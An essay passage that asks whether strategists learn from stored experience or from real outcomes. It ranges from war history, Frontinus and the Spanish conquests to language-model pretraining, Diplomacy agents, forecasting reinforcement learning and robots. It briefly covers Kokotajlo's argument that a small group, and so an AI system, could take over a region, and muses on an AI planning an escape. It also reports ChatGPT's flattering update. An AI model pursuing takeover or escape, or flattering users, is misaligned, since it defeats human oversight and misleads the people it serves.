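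Large states probably did not cause the military changes, because stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) also found that military technology advanced with the world's population and with contact between regions, but not with the size or government of the society using it. Societies therefore seem to have got many of their weapons from one another rather than by reflecting on their own defeats.

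War is harder to measure than farming. The 2022 study measured it mainly by the variety of a society's weapons and defences, on the grounds that people buy expensive armour when their neighbours threaten them. The researchers report a correlation above 0.9 between this measure and a measure of how severe wars were. But a pattern from one century to the next cannot show that any particular state reorganised itself because of a war. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reports that other scholars have made the same complaint about the field in general.

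Their review also describes a serious error in a 2019 paper in which several of Seshat's creators used the database to claim that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data were missing, and that the researchers had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that there were none. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the paper was retracted in 2021. The 2022 study filled gaps with a standard statistical method, which is safer, but its results still depend a good deal on historians' judgements about poorly documented societies.

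According to Big Think, Turchin has said that most archaeologists reject the warfare theory because they don't like to think war can do any good. Some may reject it for that reason, but the doubts about mechanism don't depend on how anyone feels about war. The Seshat results make it more plausible that conflict shaped how states organised themselves, but provide much less evidence that it made rulers better at choosing whom to fight, or when.

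### What the result of a war can teach

Rulers who learned only from victory and defeat would have had few examples. Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, an attempt to list every violent conflict since 1400 with at least 32 deaths, has 3,708 entries. AlphaZero played that many games of Go every 22 seconds in training. The Correlates of War project, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007.

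A government makes thousands of decisions during a war. Suppose that one of them, such as calling up reserves a week early, raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. To discover this from results alone, we would need many wars in which one side called up its reserves early and an equally strong opponent did not. Over n such wars, chance typically moves the share of wins by about 0.5/√n, and researchers usually want an effect at least twice that large before they take it seriously. If the decision adds δ to the chance of winning, the number of wars needed is about

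n = (2 × 0.5/δ)² = 1/δ²

Detecting an improvement of one percentage point in the chance of winning would take 10,000 wars. States have fought one another about once every two years since 1816, so collecting that many would take around 20,000 years, even if every war were suitable. With 95 wars, a decision's effect would be noticeable only if it raised the chance of winning above 60%. With all 3,708 conflicts in Brecke's catalogue, the threshold falls to about 51.6%.

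Checking many decisions at once also produces false lessons. If a historian examined 1,000 practices that made no difference, about 23 would appear to help and another 23 to do harm, just by chance. An army that learned only from final results would learn many such false lessons. Real wars are even less informative, because the two sides are rarely equal and new weapons keep changing which decisions are good.

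The result of a war between evenly matched sides carries one bit of information, so the results of all 3,708 conflicts carry at most 3,708 bits, about as much as an 80-word paragraph. Military manuals are longer than that because people see much more of a war than its result. An officer can see that a bridge collapsed under the guns or that an order arrived too late, and he can conclude from a single collapse that the bridge should have been stronger. Most of what people have learned about war must have come from observations like these.

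### How much a culture remembers

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally against relying on selection between cultures. Most large cultures have lasted for thousands of years, so selection seldom removes one. When it does, the cause may have little to do with any particular one of the culture's thousands of customs. Meanwhile, fashion, new technology and contact with neighbours keep changing those customs. A people that conquered others thanks to one good idea may have lost it a few centuries later. Selection would then do little more than remove new mistakes, and cultures would retain only lessons that are simple, widely applicable and very important.

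The essay compares farming with traditional medicine. Farmers see the harvest every year and can often tell what caused a good one, so their methods are usually sensible. Modern breeding has still improved on them enormously. Healers treat many people who would have recovered anyway, which makes useless remedies look effective. Hardly any traditional medicine works, apart from simple treatments such as setting broken bones.

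War has something in common with both farming and medicine. Soldiers soon find out whether a wall keeps attackers out, so fortification should improve much as farming does. But a king who makes an alliance and is not invaded may never know whether the alliance was the reason. Strategy, as distinct from tactics and engineering, is probably closer to medicine.

The argument from rare extinctions applies better to civilisations than to small groups. In New Guinea, the groups were often clans of a few hundred people, and as many as 31% of them disappeared in a generation. Turchin's simulation includes the constant loss of useful customs, but those customs still survive where war is intense enough. This shows only that selection could outpace the loss, since nobody has measured how quickly real states lose good institutions.

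Another reply is that people do not wait for selection, because a group that debates its options can reject a bad plan before anyone dies from it. In *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection*, Boehm (1996) studied accounts of three nonliterate tribal societies debating what to do in an emergency.

Groups can also recognise a good idea and adopt it without waiting for groups that lack it to die out. At least four chiefdoms ruled Hawaii when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Turchin and colleagues recount that Western weapons helped Kamehameha I unite the islands very soon after they became available. A successful neighbour's system of government is harder to copy than a gun, because anyone can see what a gun does, but an observer can't easily tell which parts of that system made it succeed.

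Deliberate design has a mixed record too. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank because they failed to develop institutions for controlling larger areas. Some may have expanded and collapsed several times, sometimes building on earlier attempts, before they found rules that worked. This kind of trial and error may be the most realistic description of how states learned.

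Memory depends on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, a chain of learners lasts for 1/(1 − f) copies on average. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on whether AI will advance as suddenly as humans did, points out that raising f from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, from 10 copies to 20. With one copy per 25-year generation, a lesson would last about 500 years instead of 250.

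Better copying helps only if there is something worth copying. Pope attributed human progress to people no longer losing what each generation had learned. But many other animals learn by imitating their parents, so they may have more trouble finding valuable lessons than passing them on. A young chimpanzee can presumably learn from its elders to stop on a hilltop and listen, but its elders have not invented treaties or siege engines that they could teach it to use. Under the evolutionary rejoinder, storing lessons and discovering them are therefore separate requirements, and culture could store lessons well while producing few strategic discoveries.

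### Books about war

Writing can preserve both a lesson and the reasons for it. *The Art of War*, traditionally attributed to Sun Tzu, a Chinese general of around 500 BCE, is mostly general advice, such as to attack where the enemy is unprepared. It leaves out nearly all the battles behind the advice, so a reader cannot check whether they support it. But general advice stays useful longer, because an enemy can still be unprepared long after armies have stopped using chariots.

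A commander can't learn an enemy's current situation from thousands of years of stored experience. Sun Tzu warned in his chapter on spies that a general can get this knowledge only from people who have it, not from spirits, past events or calculation. Lee made much the same point about Taiwan's hidden troops and weapons.

In the first century CE, Sextus Julius Frontinus, a Roman general who had governed Britain, collected several hundred incidents in his *Stratagems* and sorted them by problem, such as how to hide one's plans. In the section on escaping from difficult places, he describes how Hannibal tied firewood to the horns of oxen, set it alight and drove the animals into the hills at night. The Romans stayed in their camp, and Hannibal got away.

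Frontinus tells his readers that they will worry less about their own tricks if they can compare them with ones that have succeeded. This is risky advice, because a collection of successes leaves out the failures, much as Chagnon's survey left out the men who died raiding. Readers can get useful ideas from Frontinus that they might not have thought of, but they can't learn how likely those ideas are to work.

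Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, discussed this kind of mistake in *On War*, published in 1832, after his death. He thought that historical examples were the best evidence in a subject based on experience, but that most writers misused them. An example can clarify an idea or show how to apply it. A single well-established case can prove that something is possible, but proving a general rule requires examining each case in detail, which he thought few writers did. He wrote that if someone listed a dozen defeats in which the attackers divided their forces, he could list a dozen victories in which they did the same.

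Clausewitz also preferred recent wars, because historians know less about older ones and the weapons and armies were too different. He thought wars before the 1740s had little to teach his contemporaries, especially about tactics. If he was right, much of the experience in the evolutionary rejoinder's "thousands of years of conflict" was already of little practical use by his time. The lessons that remained useful would be closer to Sun Tzu's advice about deception and information than to Frontinus's cases.

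Anyone who learns from these books, including a language model, may also learn their mistakes. The writers, like everyone else, had trouble working out why a side had won, and the books preserve their wrong explanations along with the right ones.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a good test of how much stored experience helps, because the two sides had inherited such different records. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had at least 150,000 inhabitants. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, ambushed his attendants and took him prisoner, although Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby.

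Jared Diamond argues in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that writing helped Pizarro succeed, along with horses, steel weapons and disease. Books gave the Spaniards access to thousands of years of history, including accounts of Cortés's recent campaign. On Diamond's account, Pizarro deliberately copied Cortés, who had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had never heard of an invasion from overseas, and he walked into Pizarro's trap with attendants who were mostly unarmed.

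Pizarro could not read, but he might have heard the story from companions who could, or from anyone who had been in Mexico. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes seizing local rulers as a standard Spanish method, not Cortés's invention. Spaniards had been fighting in the Caribbean and Central America for decades, and both Cortés and Pizarro had spent many years there before their expeditions to Mexico and Peru. They probably learned more from practice and from other conquistadors than from books. What they learned still counts as stored experience, but much of it was only about 30 years old.

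In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, uses these conquests to argue that a small group can take over a large region within a few years without a large technological lead, and that an AI system might therefore be able to do the same. He gives considerable credit to the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Disease gave Europeans no comparable advantage there, so it cannot explain every such conquest.

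Historians of Mexico and Peru generally put more weight on disease and local allies. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. In the final siege, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Pizarro also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

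Having allies doesn't rule out strategic skill, since Cortés had to win them over and keep them. But the Tlaxcalans had their own aims. They had fought the Spaniards before joining them, and may have seen Cortés as useful in their generations-long war with the Aztecs. If so, the fall of Tenochtitlan was partly the work of local strategists who had long experience of the Aztecs and had read no European books.

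The successful expeditions are also a biased sample. Hernando de Soto was one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, so he knew the method first-hand. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and spent years marching through what is now the southeastern United States, where he too seized local leaders. He found no empire to take over, and he and about half of his men died. His experience was much less useful among many independent chiefdoms than it had been in Peru, where capturing one man could paralyse a centralised state.

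The Incas learned quickly once they knew what they faced. In 1536 Manco Inca, one of Atahualpa's half-brothers, led a revolt against the Spaniards. His forces had discovered that horses were of little use in narrow mountain valleys, and they destroyed several Spanish columns by trapping them in gorges and rolling boulders down on them. They had learned this within four years, from real outcomes and without a written record, but by then the Spaniards held the capital and reinforcements were arriving by sea. An account of what had happened to Moctezuma might have persuaded Atahualpa to bring his army into the square at Cajamarca, though it could not have taught him how to fight cavalry.

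## AI systems that learn from records and from real outcomes

AI systems can learn from the experience of others, as the Spaniards in Peru could, and from their own, as Manco Inca's forces had to. Developers first train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and they have begun to train some of them on the results of real events. If the replacement reading is right, this training could eventually produce a good strategist without a simulator.

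### Pretraining as a crude form of evolution

In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so it must inherit a great deal. Karpathy doesn't know how to replicate evolution, but imitating documents from the internet also gives a system a lot of knowledge to start with, which later training can build on.

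He learned the value of this from a failed project at OpenAI, a program that was supposed to learn to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking a mouse. The program started with no prior knowledge, and its random clicks so rarely earned a reward that it had almost nothing to learn from. Similar programs now work much better because developers start with a language model. Barak and Edelman's arithmetic about long chains of steps explains the difference, since a good prior makes a dead end less likely at each step.

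Patel objected that evolution gave people a way of learning, not a stock of knowledge. Karpathy thinks pretraining provides some of both. A model that learns to predict text memorises many facts and also develops general procedures for working with whatever is in its prompt. He wants to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, because he finds that models rely on what they remember and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. That weakness matters in strategy because a surprise attack works best when nobody has seen one like it.

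A model's memory of its training text is also blurred. Patel calculates that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits per token of training text. While the model is running, it uses about 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the training text to a book someone read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. An AI system planning an escape from a difficult place would therefore probably do better with the text of Frontinus in its prompt than with only what it retained from training.

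### Imitation and consequences

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks that language models are the wrong place to start. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models learn what a person would say, but a learner needs to know what will happen. He also argues that imitation doesn't provide a prior, or first guess at the truth, because a model without a goal has nothing to check its guesses against.

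This seems too strong. A guess can be good before anybody checks it, and a model that has read about bridges will presumably design better ones than a random program as soon as someone starts scoring the designs. Patel pointed out that models trained first on text and then by reinforcement had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. He is right, and in this respect mathematics is more like Go than war.

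Sutton's better argument is that the world is too big for anyone to learn in advance. A new employee becomes useful by finding out what the company's particular clients want, which no training data could have contained. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, also say that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Lee would agree, but he takes this as a reason to doubt that AI systems will become superhuman strategists, while Sutton takes it as a reason to let them learn from the world.

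Patel asked how an agent could learn from something like a start-up, which may pay off only once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he developed in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V of how well things are going, and after each step it calculates

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old situation, s′ is the new one and r is any reward received on the way. Suppose a founder puts the chance of success at 5%, and then a large customer signs up and raises it to 7%. Counting success as 1, δ is 0.02, and this small increase rewards whatever won the customer, years before anyone sells the company.

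The method makes credit assignment easier, but only if the estimate V is roughly right. A game program can correct V by finishing millions of games, but someone who starts two companies in a lifetime has to take most of V from other people's experience. Even a learner of Sutton's kind may therefore need inherited knowledge when outcomes are rare.

Sutton set out a broader programme with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They accept that agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended real problems, but they also think that imitation is approaching its limit. They argue that a system trained only on human thought from a thousand years ago would have explained physical events in religious terms, and that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world. They therefore want future agents to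 learn from "grounded rewards", signals from the environment such as exam results, profits or a user's resting heart rate.

Their main example of success is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. But a computer could check every step of those proofs exactly and with very little computation, so AlphaProof had most of what a simulator provides. Their examples from daily life, such as a health assistant that adjusts its advice over many months, are proposals. Rewards based on real outcomes can also mislead. For example, an enemy could easily lure a general into a trap if the general were rewarded for each mile of ground gained.

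### What self-play missed in Diplomacy

AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's view that a learner doesn't need human examples. The board game Diplomacy is a harder case for that view. Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. An army usually needs support to advance, often from another player's army, so a player who can't find partners soon gets stuck. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can show their intentions only through their moves.

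A computer can simulate the rules of Diplomacy perfectly, so an agent can learn the game by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (October 2022) describes an agent called DORA that trained only this way, without seeing any human games. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

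*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which introduced DORA, tested agents of this kind against programs that imitated human players. Stopping self-play early made an agent more effective against these programs, as did using a fixed model trained on human games to suggest moves. So beyond some point, more practice in a perfect simulator could make an agent worse at playing with humanlike partners.

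The number of players explains much of this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. There is no such guarantee with seven players, because each player's success depends on what the others expect. Copies of a system that train together can settle on conventions that work among themselves but can fail with other players, much as a habit of driving on the left causes accidents in countries that drive on the right.

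The researchers' solution was to reward an agent for winning but penalise it for straying too far from human play. In simplified form, the agent chooses move a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often a human would make that move, Q(a) is how well the agent expects it to turn out, and λ sets the pull of human habit. Suppose humans support a neighbour 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and the agent values attacking at 0.1 more. With λ at 1, it attacks 22% of the time, almost as a human would. With λ at 0.1 it attacks 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.02 it attacks 97% of the time.

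*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) tested two such agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. A month later Meta presented Cicero, which, unlike those agents, negotiated in writing. It had learned from the messages in about 40,000 human games. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

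Diplomacy supports Lee's claim that the other people are the hard part of any simulation. It also suggests a way to address this problem, since records of human play supplied much of what the rules left out. But the human players played for fun and met each agent only a limited number of times, so they had little chance to find its weaknesses. A general would also have far fewer records of how a particular enemy government behaves.

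### Training on questions about the future

Forecasting is where developers have gone furthest in training language models on real outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, began with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The researchers knew the answers. The model did not, and it saw only the question and news headlines from before a chosen date. It reasoned in writing, gave a probability f that the event would happen, and received the reward

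R = −(f − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average of (f − y)² over many questions is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

This reward encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of the event is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The second comes from luck, which skill cannot remove. For an event with a 70% chance and a forecast of 60%, the penalty is 0.01 for error and 0.21 for luck. Learning from outcomes therefore takes many questions, for much the same reason that a ruler learns little from the result of one war.

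During training, the model answered each question several times, and the program made its better-scoring answers more likely. One standard method also divides each answer's advantage by the spread of the scores, which turned out to make the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model gives one answer of 90% and another of 100%. Nine times out of ten the event happens and the 100% answer scores better by 0.01, but the other time it scores worse by 0.19. The 90% answer is therefore better on average, but dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so training favours the 100% answer nine times out of ten.

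With that method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 8% were, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence, so the researchers added penalties for both. They also showed the model each question only once, because it memorized the answers on a second pass.

The best version trained on another 100,000 questions, which a language model had written from sources such as news articles, and combined seven answers to each test question. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, a much larger model from OpenAI. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Together, training and combining answers closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

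Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question, which would have earned $52 on $433 staked. Nearly all the profit came from questions where market prices didn't strongly favor one outcome. Where they did, the model did no better than chance at betting against the market. Many of the questions, such as how hot London would get on a certain day or whether Southampton would win a football match, had little to do with strategy.

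The company Mantic later trained a larger model on about 10,000 past questions. On its scale, saying 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. Giving every event an 18.8% chance, the rate at which similar events had happened in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Before this training, the model already scored 16 points above that simple rule, with the help of research done by Mantic's system. Training on outcomes added another 7. Pretraining evidently gave the model a useful prior, despite Sutton's objection that it lacks a goal.

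### Past questions and live ones

*OpenForecaster*, an essay on a model trained to forecast, explains that training on questions about the true future would be very slow, because a useful signal would take at least weeks to arrive. But a language model's training data end at a certain date, so later events are still in the future for the model, even if they have already happened.

The difficulty is keeping the answers out of the information the model receives. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), from the same project, describes giving the model only articles published at least a month before each answer became known. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes an archive built to hide everything after a chosen date, including search trends and financial data. It reports large gains, but on a test of only 100 questions.

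Such an archive is in effect a simulator built from records, and models trained on one have performed well for their size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters matched a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved another model's Brier score by 27%, enough to beat a model from the same family seven times its size.

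*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trained three small models on new outcomes instead of archived records. Each evening, the system gave the models 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The models searched the web and made forecasts. The next evening, the system looked up what had happened and updated the models. After eight days, their forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated, and on some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

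This puts the replacement reading into practice, since every score comes from a real outcome. But about 36% of answers weren't available in time, so the system discarded those questions, leaving roughly 2,600 over the eight days. The method also favours events that settle quickly. Han and colleagues let the models look at betting sites, so the training may partly have taught them to find and copy the crowd's estimate.

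Questions that take longer to resolve are harder to use for training. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 680 questions whose answers would be known only after training had finished. This stopped the model from looking up the answers, but it also meant they couldn't be used to reward the model. Grading forecasts against a rubric of written criteria can provide an immediate reward, but it brings back the human judgement that Silver and Sutton hoped to leave behind.

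### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems but that the systems might overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* lists some of the questions, including the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. It cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world and that the cup covers only four months.

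The win is better evidence for inheritance than for learning from outcomes. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, too little for much training. Mantic had beaten most of the professionals in an earlier cup with ordinary language models that had no special training in forecasting. Developers themselves do learn from past questions. They change a system's instructions, run it again on the same questions with its memory wiped, and keep the changes that work.

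Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict contests. It adds that AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of questions. The writer used to think these systems would be at a disadvantage because they lack the feel for events that people get from living. He now thinks this matters less, because a system can do a week of his research in half an hour. In one case, a system read Amharic election results from the files of Ethiopia's election board. If he is right, an AI system may not need everything that a general's memoir leaves out, at least to predict events.

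### Robots that practise on real objects

Most walking robots learn in simulators, because repairing real ones after falls is expensive. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley trained a four-legged robot entirely in the real world. It started on its back with no examples to copy, and within an hour it had learned to roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to stay up or get back on its feet. With a standard training method, the robot learned to roll over but never to walk.

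An hour was enough because the robot used each real movement many times. It had no simulator, so it learned a model of what its movements would do and practised inside that model, checking it against reality as it went. This worked because a leg behaves much the same way from one minute to the next and the result of a movement is clear at once. A strategist could model a rival in the same way, but it would have far less data, and the rival might change.

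In November 2025, the robot software company Physical Intelligence presented Recap, a method that used much more human help. Its model first learned from people who steered robots by remote control. Then the robots tried tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso while people took over to correct some of their mistakes. A second network, much like Sutton's V, estimated how close each attempt was to success, which showed the actions that had helped. After rounds of several hundred attempts, one robot made coffee for 13 hours. On the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many per hour as before and failed about half as often.

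### Products that learn from their users

Software that many people use can collect outcomes far faster than a robot. Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests what a programmer might type next. In September 2025 the company explained how it trains this feature on whether people accept the suggestions. As an illustration, suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

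0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to speak up only when that chance is above 25%. Cursor could release a new version and collect data on it within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Quick feedback can measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the ratings had helped weaken another reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The ratings reflected whether people liked an answer, which is easier to judge in a few seconds than whether it was good advice.

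| Learner | Amount of practice | Time to feedback | Result | Human data or simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues' forecaster | About 110,000 past questions | None, since the answers were known | Brier score of 0.190, from 0.215 | Pretraining on text, archive of headlines |
| Mantic's forecaster | About 10,000 past questions | None | Score of 45.8, from 38.6 | Pretraining on text, stored research |
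| Han and colleagues' forecasters | About 2,600 scored live questions | One day | Better than before training, sometimes better than GPT-5.4 | Pretraining on text, live web |
| DayDreamer's walking robot | One hour | Almost immediate | Walked, while a standard method only rolled over | No human examples, a simulator it learned itself |
| Physical Intelligence's robots | Several hundred attempts a round | Minutes | Hardest tasks more than twice as fast | Human demonstrations and corrections |
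| Cursor's suggestions | Over 400 million requests a day | Seconds, then about two hours per update | 28% higher acceptance rate | Pretraining on code, users' choices |

Only the walking robot learned without human examples, and its task was the simplest. The others all started with a prior from human data, so they combined inheritance with learning from real outcomes, as people do according to the evolutionary rejoinder.

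### Opponents who adapt

Forecasters can practise on historical records because a prediction about the weather or an election hardly ever changes the result. The records show what happened after a government's decision, so they can be used to score any number of forecasts about it. Strategists need to know what would have followed a different decision, which the records can't show because it never happened.

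Conditional forecasts, such as how defunding the police would affect crime, come closer to what decision-makers need. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the essay, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the essay thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters.

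Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Countries tend to mobilise their armies when they expect to be attacked, so a forecaster could correctly say that war is more likely if a country mobilises. A leader who kept the army at home because of that forecast might invite the attack. Historical records mix the causes of decisions with their effects in this way throughout, and more training on them would not fix the problem. Making decisions at random and comparing the results would fix it, but governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to mobilise.

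Financial markets are the best existing test against opponents who adapt, because traders profit by being right when others are wrong. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, another betting site. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months.

The second result is not conclusive evidence of skill, because it is the sixth-best return in the site's history, and someone would rank sixth even if only luck mattered. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake about 55,000 times is at most 1 in 55,000. If a million people tried, up to 18 on average would succeed by luck alone. Presumably far fewer have risked everything so many times, so skill probably played a part, but we can't tell how much from the return alone.

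Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, who expects AI systems to dominate betting sites soon. They would then compete mainly with one another, and each would face better opponents as it improved. This would be much like self-play, except that real events would decide who won.

Spam filters have been in a contest of this kind for decades. Senders change their wording, the filters learn from what users report, and neither side wins for good. A mistake does little harm, and new messages keep arriving for the filters to learn from. A government that wants to know how a rival will respond to an ultimatum can't send thousands of ultimatums to find out. It could test the rival with smaller demands, but the rival would be learning from them too.
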